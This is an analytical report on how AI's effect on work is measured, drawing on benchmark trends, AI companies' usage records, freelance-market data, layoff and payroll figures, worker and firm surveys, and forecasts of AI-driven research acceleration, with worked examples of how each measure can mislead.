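A time horizon is not a helpful summary when success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. On the MIT curve, the success rate falls to 50% at about 100 hours. That would give mostly outdated models a far longer horizon than METR's lower estimate of 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. At an 80% success rate, however, even the best models in the study could handle only tasks of up to about five minutes.

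Measuring the speed of progress by task length is misleading in the same way. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. But on their curve, a task twice as long lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.08, so a small improvement in the models is enough to double the length. With METR's slope, the same rate of improvement would double the length in about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

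METR tests long programming tasks, so its horizons are still informative about those, but they are a poor guide to whether an agent can handle a 30-hour animation or a two-page letter.

### Extending the line to 50%

The share of Remote Labor Index projects that AI could do rose from 2.5% on October 28, 2025, to 15.8% on July 6, 2026. If that trend continues in log-odds, the share will reach 50% in early February 2027. Forecasters often use log-odds because a straight line through the percentages would eventually pass 100%. The log-odds rose from −3.66 to −1.67, or about 0.24 a month, and at that rate they would take another seven months to reach zero, which is equivalent to 50%.

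That date changes a great deal under other reasonable assumptions:

| Assumption | Date at which the rate reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| Log-odds keep rising at the same rate | February 2027 |
| The first agent had 3 successes, not 6 | December 2026 |
| The first agent had 12 successes, not 6 | June 2027 |
| Half of the rise in log-odds came from the new set-up and won't recur | September 2027 |
| The July result was 8.3% (Opus 4.8, with a $50 budget) | October 2027 |
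| The percentage itself rises in a straight line | April 2028 |
| Log-odds rise at the pace of the MIT study from July 2026 | April 2031 |

Luck alone could plausibly have produced three or 12 successes at the start instead of six. The scaffold and the budget matter more than luck. A developer can add a critic to an agent that has none, or raise a budget from $30 to $150, but achieving the same gain again would require another improvement of equal size. The remaining projects may also be harder than the ones AI has already done. For example, giving an agent twice as much time would not enable it to transcribe a song if it cannot hear the difference between two chords.

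The latest date in the table looks too pessimistic. Fable 5 is no longer the best model, and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 31.4% on AutomationBench, compared with 17.4% for Fable 5 in the same OpenAI table. If gains of that size carry over to freelance projects, the automation rate could pass 50% during 2027. But two data points, with a change in set-up between them, are weak evidence for any particular month.

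The MIT trend is cleaner because every model got the same prompt and no tools. The rise from 60% to 70% between mid-2024 and late 2025 is an increase in log-odds of about 0.35 a year. At that pace, the rate would reach roughly 92% on 1.5-hour tasks by the start of 2030. Mertens and colleagues project 88% to 97% for most of their tasks by 2030, depending on length, and 78% to 91% for answers better than an average worker's. They consider these figures an upper bound, since developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power as fast as they have. However, the trend covers only models that answer once in plain text, so it leaves out whatever agents gain from using software and revising their work.

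A success rate above 90% on the MIT tasks would not imply a similar rate on freelance projects. On the MIT study's curve, the best models of late 2025 would produce a usable answer about 65% of the time for an 11.5-hour task, the median length on the Remote Labor Index. The best agent at that time completed 2.5% of the index's projects. People in both studies reported similar amounts of work, but 700 words of advice based on a complete brief is a very different product from a set of 3D models and animations.

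### What a self-contained brief leaves out

Brand and Burnham argue that even perfect scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI can do a whole job. In all three tests the agent gets one brief, works alone and hands in one set of files. Nobody answers its questions, changes the request halfway through or comments on a draft. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply the input files an agent needs, without the clutter of a real workplace. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files, but no company policies, wider strategy or other work competing for attention.

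Much of a professional's job is producing the kind of brief these tests start with. An architect has to find out that the client cares more about storage than a bigger bath, and a lawyer has to notice that the client has asked the wrong question. Tests based on freelance projects miss less of this work because freelancers often work with little context. However, the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require direct contact with the client, such as tutoring, and covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that as scores rise, AI systems will become more useful assistants for separate tasks, not replacements for employees.

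Some newer tests try to include more of the working day. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on 18 models that had to follow an organisation's rules through simulated nine-hour days while their responsibilities changed. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the other models completed fewer than 20%. Fable 5.2's result suggests that agents can handle more than short, tidy assignments. But the workplace was simulated, so the limits described earlier for copies of software and simulated colleagues also apply here.

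In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and held the models to the standard they apply to people. The models had to gather the context themselves. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the test covered 11 tasks and six models. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the grading criteria. As with partial credit on OSWorld 2.0, that does not mean they finished 65% of the tasks.

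Epoch then tried newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models she tested, including the two in the title, met the standard for an employee. The sample was small, with eleven tasks at one research organisation, and people may be strict about work that could replace their own. Even so, these tasks require more of an agent than a freelance brief does. They still leave out the part of the job that involves choosing tasks, because someone at Epoch had already done that.

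## Records of how AI is used at work

Usage records show which tasks people hand over to AI and how much of each task they still do themselves, which tests like Epoch's don't measure. AI companies have the most detailed records because every request passes through their servers.

### From a conversation to an occupation

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, started with data from January 2025. The reports use roughly the same method each time:

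1. Anthropic draws a sample. For the January 2026 report, according to iAfrica, it took 1 million conversations from Claude.ai, the chat service, and 1 million requests from the API, the connection through which customers' own software sends work to Claude.
2. Claude reads each conversation and matches it to an O*NET task. It also answers a fixed set of questions. Anthropic lists task complexity, skill level, purpose, Claude's autonomy and success.
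3. Claude decides how the person and the AI worked together, choosing from five patterns that Anthropic groups into automation and augmentation.
4. Anthropic adds up the results and credits each task to the occupation that usually does it.

Automation includes "directive" requests, such as asking for a translation and taking the result, and "feedback loops". Augmentation includes learning about a subject, getting feedback from Claude and refining work with it.

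The distinction between automation and augmentation is unclear. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Anthropic classifies this as a feedback loop, and therefore as automation. But the user judged the draft before asking for a change, so a reader could just as well call it augmentation.

The percentages measure each task's share of Claude use, not how much of that work involves AI. Correcting errors in software was the most common task in November 2025, at 6% of Claude.ai conversations. If people used Claude twice as much for everything, the figure would still be 6%, although AI would be involved in far more debugging.

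### Anthropic's reports since September 2025

Anthropic (2025) reported in September that 77% of business use through the API followed automation patterns, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. Some of this gap comes from the nature of the API, since a program can send Claude an invoice and store the answer without any further exchange. An employee may still check every answer later in the company's own system, but Anthropic can't see those checks.

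On Claude.ai, the balance moved back and forth during 2025, according to figures from Anthropic (2026):

| Sample | Automation | Augmentation | Directive requests alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

Anthropic thinks new features such as file creation and memory may have encouraged people to work with Claude more closely in the autumn, and that the underlying trend is still towards automation. Three samples are weak evidence for a trend. People who delegate a lot may also have moved to other products. If half of 100 chats are automated and 20 of those move to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the automated share on the chat service falls from 50% to 37.5%, even though nobody delegates less.

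The January 2026 report also introduced a stricter measure of how much of a job Claude can do, which weights each task by its importance and by how often Claude succeeds at it. For example, if a job has three equally important tasks and people use Claude for two of them, with success rates of 90% and 50%, plain coverage is 67% but success-weighted coverage is 47%. Data entry keyers and database architects scored high on this measure. Success rates fell as tasks got longer, as they do in METR's tests. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told Axios that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026).

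Anthropic sampled a single week, February 5 to 12, for its March 2026 report, but sampled continuously for the June report. The continuous sample shows how much the choice of week can matter. Requests about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Many conversations weren't about work, with personal use rising from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

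The June report also compared how much freedom Claude had in different products. Claude rated its freedom in each conversation from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more to Claude Code for the same kind of work. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took a single prompt. The difference in freedom remained when conversations used the same model, so it probably depends more on the product than on the model's ability.

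Counting conversations also gives short and long jobs equal weight. Conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. Explanations are the most common output by number of conversations, but apps would account for a much larger share of the computing.

Anthropic has since studied scientists separately, in a November 2026 analysis of 207,049 research sessions that EconoTimes describes in *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions, while Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on it. The scientists surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results, so the most common use of AI in a job is not necessarily the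 part of the job that matters most.

### Observed exposure in two groups of occupations

In March 2026, Anthropic combined its usage records with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings to produce a measure called observed exposure. The measure covers only feasible tasks with enough work-related use and gives automation more weight. Anthropic weights tasks by the time workers spend on them to get a figure for each occupation, then weights occupations by employment to get a figure for a group.

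The veterinary clinic's office manager had a theoretical exposure of 27.5%, weighted by hours. Suppose the records show automated use for drafting job adverts (one hour a week), augmented use for routine emails (three hours) and for summarising safety guidance (one hour), and nothing for the manager's other tasks. If augmented use counts for half, observed exposure is (1 + 1.5 + 0.5) ÷ 40, or 7.5%.

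Theoretical exposure is similar for computer and mathematical occupations (94%) and office and administrative ones (90%), but actual use is much less even. In November 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up 46% of API traffic, although these occupations account for 4% of US employment. Office and administrative tasks made up 13% of the traffic, and those occupations account for roughly 12% of employment. Relative to the number of workers, API use was therefore more than ten times as high for computer and mathematical occupations.

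Observed exposure can be low because of the legal and technical obstacles described in the first section, or because people do the task with another company's product. Much office work takes place in Microsoft's programs, which have their own AI assistant, and Anthropic has no record of that assistant's use when it runs on another company's model. When Anthropic surveyed its users, their estimates of how much of their work AI could do were higher than observed exposure but lower than theoretical exposure.

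### What usage records miss

Anthropic also cannot see what happens to Claude's output after a conversation ends. A manager may send a draft contract unchanged, rewrite it or throw it away, and all three look the same in the records. Claude rates a conversation's success from the text alone, so it may miss an error that the user also missed.

Having a model label the data can distort the figures even if it is usually right, especially for rare tasks. Suppose 10,000 of a million conversations are about drafting contracts. The model correctly labels 90% of these but gives the same label to 1% of the others. It counts 9,000 real cases and 9,900 false ones, so contract drafting appears almost twice as common as it is.

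Inferring users' occupations from their tasks causes another problem, because people may use AI for tasks that usually belong to a different job. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users. Of the messages about tasks specific to an occupation, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's own. For example, a salesperson might use ChatGPT to explore customer data, which used to be an analyst's task. A method that assigns every task to its usual occupation would count this as AI use by analysts.

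These messages were 16.8% of all work-related messages, which implies that only about 39% of work messages were specific to any occupation and the rest concerned tasks common to many jobs.

OpenAI followed this up in *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), using the roles that customers of its business product gave when they signed up. The Chinese news service 财联社, in *OpenAI最新研究* (2026), reports that the company tracked about 6,200 workers. Tasks from other occupations that workers had already tried made up 13.1% of their AI activity in April 2026 and 25.9% in July. Part of this rise may come from the method, since the longer researchers follow someone, the more tasks count as already tried. In a comparison that avoids this problem, workers who had used AI for a particular task outside their role used it for that task the next month 23.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% for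 similar workers who had not. Some of these tasks do become routine, but most did not recur the following month.

In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) released data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. These activities, such as preparing teaching materials, are broader than O*NET tasks and are not tied to a single occupation, so using them requires less guesswork about users' jobs. The data cover consumer use of ChatGPT, not what businesses automate through OpenAI's API.

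### AI's share of the work at AI companies

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but the share depends on how a company measures it. Suppose an agent writes 200 lines, and an engineer deletes 50 of them and adds 20. The agent wrote 150 of the remaining 170 lines, or 88%. If the company counts commits (saved sets of changes) that involved AI, the share is 100%. If the engineer spent 110 minutes planning and testing the change while the agent worked for 10, the agent did 8% of the work measured by time. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers reviewed and accepted it, but a share of code doesn't measure that review work.

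Self-reports provide a different measure. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work. This is the share of work that involved Claude, not the share Claude did. It includes some work that staff would not otherwise have attempted. One engineer told Anthropic that they now work on databases and user interfaces, where they would once have been "scared to touch stuff".

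*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reported that agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary in Korean, gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research teams and explains the calculation. Human hours are the number of employees multiplied by 40 hours a week. Agent hours cover sessions that an employee started. The hours of any sub-agents (helpers that an agent starts itself) count separately, so four sub-agents running in parallel for 15 minutes count as one hour.

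A ratio of 6 to 1 does not mean that AI does six sevenths of Anthropic's work, because an agent may spend an hour on an approach that the engineer rejects in a minute, and an employee may spend an hour deciding what the company should build. Agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) points out that the company's paper does not discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

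Some figures have also changed meaning as other outlets repeated them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents. According to Park, the 22% is the share of 2,000 one-line chat summaries that a classifier labeled as being about planning, monitoring or instructing agents. Anthropic did not measure how long the chats took.

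Measures of output are closer to what a company cares about. Anthropic's engineers made 5.1 times as many commits per person as in December 2025, and its sales staff closed more deals each. Wilmers and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of agents by following the same people over time and comparing 192 engineers who had started using agents with 74 who had not. Those who had started using agents added much more code afterward. However, when they started was not random, and an engineer may start using agents in the same month that a large project begins.

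The extra code does not seem to be worse. Anthropic compared code by agents with code that the same person had written by hand in the same month and for the same part of the program. Engineers were no more likely to delete the agents' code within 90 days or reverse the changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) also found no rise in reversed changes at another company. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's results because the company has not released the data. Researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the company's motives because it was expected to sell shares to the public soon.

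### More code, fewer extra releases

Commits are an intermediate step towards the finished software that customers use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also examined the later stages, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

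Amdahl's law could explain a gap of this size. If coding makes up about 36% of the work on a release, making it 2.8 times as fast raises output by 30%, provided everything else takes as long as before. The rest of the work might be deciding what to build, testing, or waiting for a colleague to approve the change. This calculation treats extra activity as extra speed, which may overstate the speedup because an agent can split the same change into more commits.

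The number of releases can also understate the gain, because a team may put more improvements into each release or use AI to write internal tools that it never publishes. The flat downloads are harder to explain this way, but the reason may only be that people have limited time to try new programs. For a company that sells software, a rise in commits like Anthropic's is therefore weak evidence of a similar rise in what customers get.

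### Freelance work

Freelance platforms record what clients ask for, what they offer to pay and whom they hire. Clients can stop hiring a freelancer without laying anyone off, so changes in demand may show up sooner on these platforms than in ordinary employment. The projects in the Remote Labor Index came from freelance platforms.

SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a June 2026 paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles. They followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Demand in the job categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%.

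Clients also changed how they chose among freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang measured how well a freelancer's education, job history, profile and client ratings predicted who got hired. In the most exposed categories, the combined predictive power of these signals fell by about 7.8% after ChatGPT's release. The posted hourly rate became a better predictor, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang call this "labor commoditization", meaning clients treat workers with different skills as more interchangeable.

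If a chatbot helps a mediocre copywriter more than a good one, clients have less reason to pay extra for the good one. The signals may also have become less informative, even if skill matters as much as before, because a polished profile reveals little when anyone can have AI polish theirs. Either way, the change was modest, because the signals kept about 92% of their predictive power.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, looked at a growing part of the same market and found larger budgets, more hours and new combinations of skills in AI-related projects. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the figures. AI-related postings had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same subcategory and month, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Freelancers hired by the hour for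 AI-related work recorded about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Most of the extra money therefore seems to pay for bigger projects rather than higher hourly rates.

The two studies are compatible because demand for routine writing can fall while demand for larger projects that involve AI grows. Upwork (2026) likewise told investors that its platform was shifting towards "higher-value, more complex work and larger clients". None of this shows that AI caused the larger budgets. A chatbot connected to a sales database may simply be a bigger job than a new web page.

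The 7% fall in demand isn't directly comparable with the 15.8% of freelance projects that AI could complete in July 2026. The first figure covers the most exposed categories over several years, when models were mostly weaker. It also includes work that clients now do themselves with AI.

### Layoffs and missing jobs

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or about 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month.

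The count relies on what companies choose to announce. Employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than falling sales, or they may replace workers with AI and call it a reorganisation. The count also leaves out people employers would have hired if not for AI. There may be many of them, since people at the 58 companies in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

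The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US tried to estimate these missing hires. According to Axios in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), they found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two organisations attribute the shortfall to a lack of hiring, not to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

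An estimate like this depends heavily on the assumed trend. In a hypothetical white-collar workforce of 50 million, assuming growth of 1% a year instead of 0.8% would add more than 600,000 "missing" jobs after six years, with nothing else changed. The cause of a shortfall also can't be identified from the shortfall alone. Higher interest rates slowed hiring in technology and finance from 2022 onwards, and some firms had over-hired during the pandemic. Over-hiring could explain a fall from the peak in 2023, but it is a weaker explanation for employment then dropping below the older trend.

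Payroll data allow a more precise comparison. The first version of the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, reported by Fortune (2025), found a 13% relative decline in employment for young workers in the most exposed occupations. With data through June 2026, the gap was 19%. This gap can be larger than the share of exposed jobs lost because it also reflects growth in less exposed occupations. For example, if the number of young workers rises from 100 to 110 in less exposed occupations and falls from 100 to 89 in exposed ones, the gap is 19%, but exposed employment has fallen by only 11%.

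The decline may not be due to AI, since it began when few companies used AI for much, and young programmers were also the most likely to suffer when technology firms stopped expanding. Comparing young and older workers at the same employer controls for problems that affect the whole company, but not for a decision to stop training beginners for reasons unrelated to AI. The gap between the two groups has widened since 2025, which fits the AI explanation better than a one-time correction after the pandemic, though a long hiring slump could also widen it.

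National figures so far give little support to claims of mass displacement. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and in July McCrory wrote that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (Fortune, 2026), even as his company's chief executive was warning of lasting job losses. McCrory's statement and the payroll result can both be true. If there were two million young workers in the exposed occupations, a 19% gap would be 380,000 people, or a little over 0.2% of the US labour force. Many of them would not be unemployed, because they would have found other work or stayed at university.

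The number of junior technical staff at Anthropic may have risen even though their share fell. According to Park, the company's staff records show that junior posts fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires between March 2025 and June 2026, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. But the company tripled in size within a year. If its technical departments grew at the same rate, they had about twice as many junior staff at the end as at the beginning. The fall in junior hiring still matters to graduates, because a smaller share of new posts is open to them.

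### Why a job count does not give a share of tasks

The number of people a firm needs is the amount of output it sells, multiplied by the human hours that each unit takes, divided by the hours each person works. AI mainly changes the hours per unit, but a job count also depends on how much customers buy. Suppose a firm has 100 billing clerks, each working 40 hours a week:

| Situation | Invoices a week | Human hours per invoice | Clerks needed |
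|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2,000 | 2 | 100 |
| AI does a quarter of the hours, same demand | 2,000 | 1.5 | 75 |
| AI does a quarter of the hours, demand rises 20% | 2,400 | 1.5 | 90 |
| AI does a quarter of the hours, demand rises by a third | 2,667 | 1.5 | 100 |
| No AI, demand falls 10% | 1,800 | 2 | 90 |

AI does the same share of the work in the middle three rows, yet the number of clerks ranges from 75 to 100. The firm needs 90 clerks whether AI does a quarter of the work or none. Payroll records would look the same in both cases, and only a count of invoices and hours could show whether the firm was using AI.

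## What workers, firms and forecasters say

Researchers can ask a firm's staff and managers whether it uses AI now, which payroll records cannot show, and what they expect next.

### Claude users on their own jobs

In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying people who use Claude, and in June it published answers from about 9,700 of them. Anthropic asked them what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, and what share it could do in 12 months. Respondents chose from five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all". Close to six in ten chose a higher band for next year than for today, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

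The answers exceed observed exposure partly because the questions are about what AI could do, not what people use it for, and partly because the respondents use AI more than most people in their occupations. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, some of whom chose to answer, and then dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions in the weeks it examined. About 30% of the remaining respondents work in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers. Another 23% are managers, compared with 7%, and only 12% are women.

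The mix of occupations alone could change the result a good deal. For example, if 60% of computer workers and 25% of everyone else expected AI to do most of their work within a year, the overall figure would be about 36% for this sample but 26% with the actual American mix of occupations. Even after correcting for occupation, the sample would still be made up of regular Claude users.

People in very different occupations expected about the same increase over the year. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people expect AI to improve broadly, but a simpler explanation is that someone who expects progress and has no particular number in mind will often pick the next band up on the answer scale, whatever their job.

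Experience made more difference to views of what AI can do now. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of work AI can do today about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. They often said AI lacks judgement, context and the ability to deal with people. Experienced workers may know parts of the job that beginners haven't seen yet, or beginners may have more routine work.

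Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, slightly below the normal annual rate of job loss in the United States. Of that 10%, 38% gave AI as a reason, which is about 4% of all respondents. Respondents worried more about others, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60%.

### Firms, workers and hours

Surveys of the whole workforce give much lower figures for actual use. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming regularly survey a national sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 and publish the results in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The US Census Bureau surveys firms. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the bureau sends questions to 200,000 businesses every two weeks and that each business answers once every twelve weeks. Kent Applied's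 *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the bureau's overall figure.

| What the survey counts | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses using AI in any business function | 24.6% | September 21 to October 4, 2026 | Kent Applied |
| The same, with 250 or more employees | 40.7% | Average of six surveys to October 4, 2026 | Willison |
| Workers using generative AI for work | 40.5% | August 2026 | Harvard University |
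| Working hours spent using it | 5.3% | August 2026 | Harvard University |
| Working hours saved by it | 2.1% | August 2026 | Harvard University |

The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* summarises a Census working paper in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026. That share is low because a firm with six employees counts as much as one with 6,000, and small firms use AI less. When the researchers weighted firms by their number of employees, the share was 32%.

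Yet *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 40.7% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. Even if everyone at the firms that report using AI used it, they would make up only 32% of employees. Part of the gap may come from differences between the surveys, since the firm survey covers only employers and leaves out farms, according to *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (Newsroom America, 2026). But some people probably use AI at firms whose managers report that the business does not.

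The share of hours is far below the share of workers because most users use AI for only part of the week. If 40.5% of workers account for all of the 5.3% of hours and work normal hours, each uses AI about 13% of the time, or five hours in a 40-hour week. They save about two hours a week. Each hour with AI saves about 24 minutes, which makes people roughly 1.4 times as fast while they are using it, well short of the doubling used in exposure ratings.

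Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 45% of workers use AI for work at least monthly and 33% save at least an hour a week. The 9% who save eight hours or more account for over half of all the hours saved, a concentration that averages don't show. Counting each person at the minimum for their group gives an average saving of at least 2.4% of a 40-hour week, close to the 2.1% in the table.

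Estimates of AI use at work depend on who runs the survey and how they ask. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports Census data from August 2026 showing that about 55% of workers use AI on the job. Estimates also vary between waves of the same survey, so a single wave is a poor guide to the trend. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 45.2% of workers used AI in May and 40.5% in August, while the share of work hours spent using AI fell from 6.3% to 5.3%. People may use AI less during the summer holidays, or the two samples may have differed.

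Rewording a survey question can change the reported rate of AI use more than a year of adoption does. In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) reports that the Census Bureau's estimate of the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The bureau then broadened its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function, and the estimate jumped to about 18%. On October 19, 2026, following an executive order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The question explains the change of name, but managers who use a chatbot to write adverts may still hesitate to describe it as "Super Intelligence".

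### What people use AI for in the same job

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and Deming, with Tyler Schumacher, also ask about individual tasks. They show workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation, then ask which they regularly do and which they use AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow" because AI is used for many tasks, but for most of these, fewer than half of the workers who do the task use AI for it.

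Theoretical exposure to AI only partly predicts its adoption. Exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption across occupations, depending on who produced the scores. Clerical workers use AI less than their exposure suggests, perhaps because of privacy rules. People with more freedom in how they work tend to use it more than expected.

The survey can also be used to check AI companies' usage records. Programs that label chats usually have no information about the user's occupation, so they tend to assign a generic task. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats are labeled as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this as a task. When a lawyer edits a contract, for example, the matching O*NET task is drafting legal documents. Bick and colleagues conclude that occupation scores built from chat logs are probably inaccurate, a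 criticism that applies to Anthropic's observed exposure measure. Their own method, however, misses anything outside a worker's ten main tasks.

Managers report wide use of AI but little effect on employment or productivity. In the winter of 2025–26, according to Tabarrok, 95.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had made no difference to their employment over the previous six months, while 2.3% said AI had increased it and 2.0% said AI had reduced it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms use AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

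The 69% is far above any Census figure for firms, even the figure for the largest ones. The countries and questions differ, and executives who agree to be surveyed may come from larger or more technically minded firms.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

All estimates of time saved in these surveys come from the workers themselves. METR tested the accuracy of such estimates in a randomised trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

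The slowdown finding is out of date, because the developers used tools from early 2025. METR ran a follow-up with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect.

METR considered the follow-up unreliable and thought it probably understated the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half the tasks without AI, and others held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Suppose AI halves the time for three of a developer's ten one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the rest. It would save 15% of the time overall, but if the developer kept those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving would be zero. Developers who run several agents at once also find it hard to say how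 long any one task took.

The first trial is therefore little evidence of how AI affects developers' speed now, but it shows that skilled people can get even the direction of the effect wrong. Nobody has shown that office workers make the same mistake when they write emails or look things up, and they might underestimate their savings instead. Still, the estimate that 2.1% of hours are saved could easily be far off, and its close match with another survey is weak confirmation because both rely on the same kind of self-report.

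### A forecast that rests largely on one company

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects far more change than these surveys have recorded. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

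METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the largest influence on this forecast. Over 11 weeks, METR examined model performance, computing power, staffing and employee surveys at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues attribute a speed-up of about 1.7 times to AI, which equals 80% of that doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8).

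That number is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. With 1.4 in place of 2, the same calculation attributes a speed-up of only 1.3 to AI. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Much of the evidence that METR found most informative had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot check most of it because Anthropic redacted it.

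Lifland and colleagues tried several methods:

| Method | When the superhuman researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their full model, limited to runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

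The methods draw heavily on METR's estimate and Anthropic's own figures, so the closeness of these dates is weaker evidence for them than it seems. If Anthropic is unusual, or METR measured the acceleration wrongly, several of the dates would move together. The latest date depends on self-reports, which Lifland and colleagues warn may be too optimistic.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that simple extrapolation from the same METR report implies superintelligence within a year. Because her argument relies on that report, it is not a second confirmation either. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

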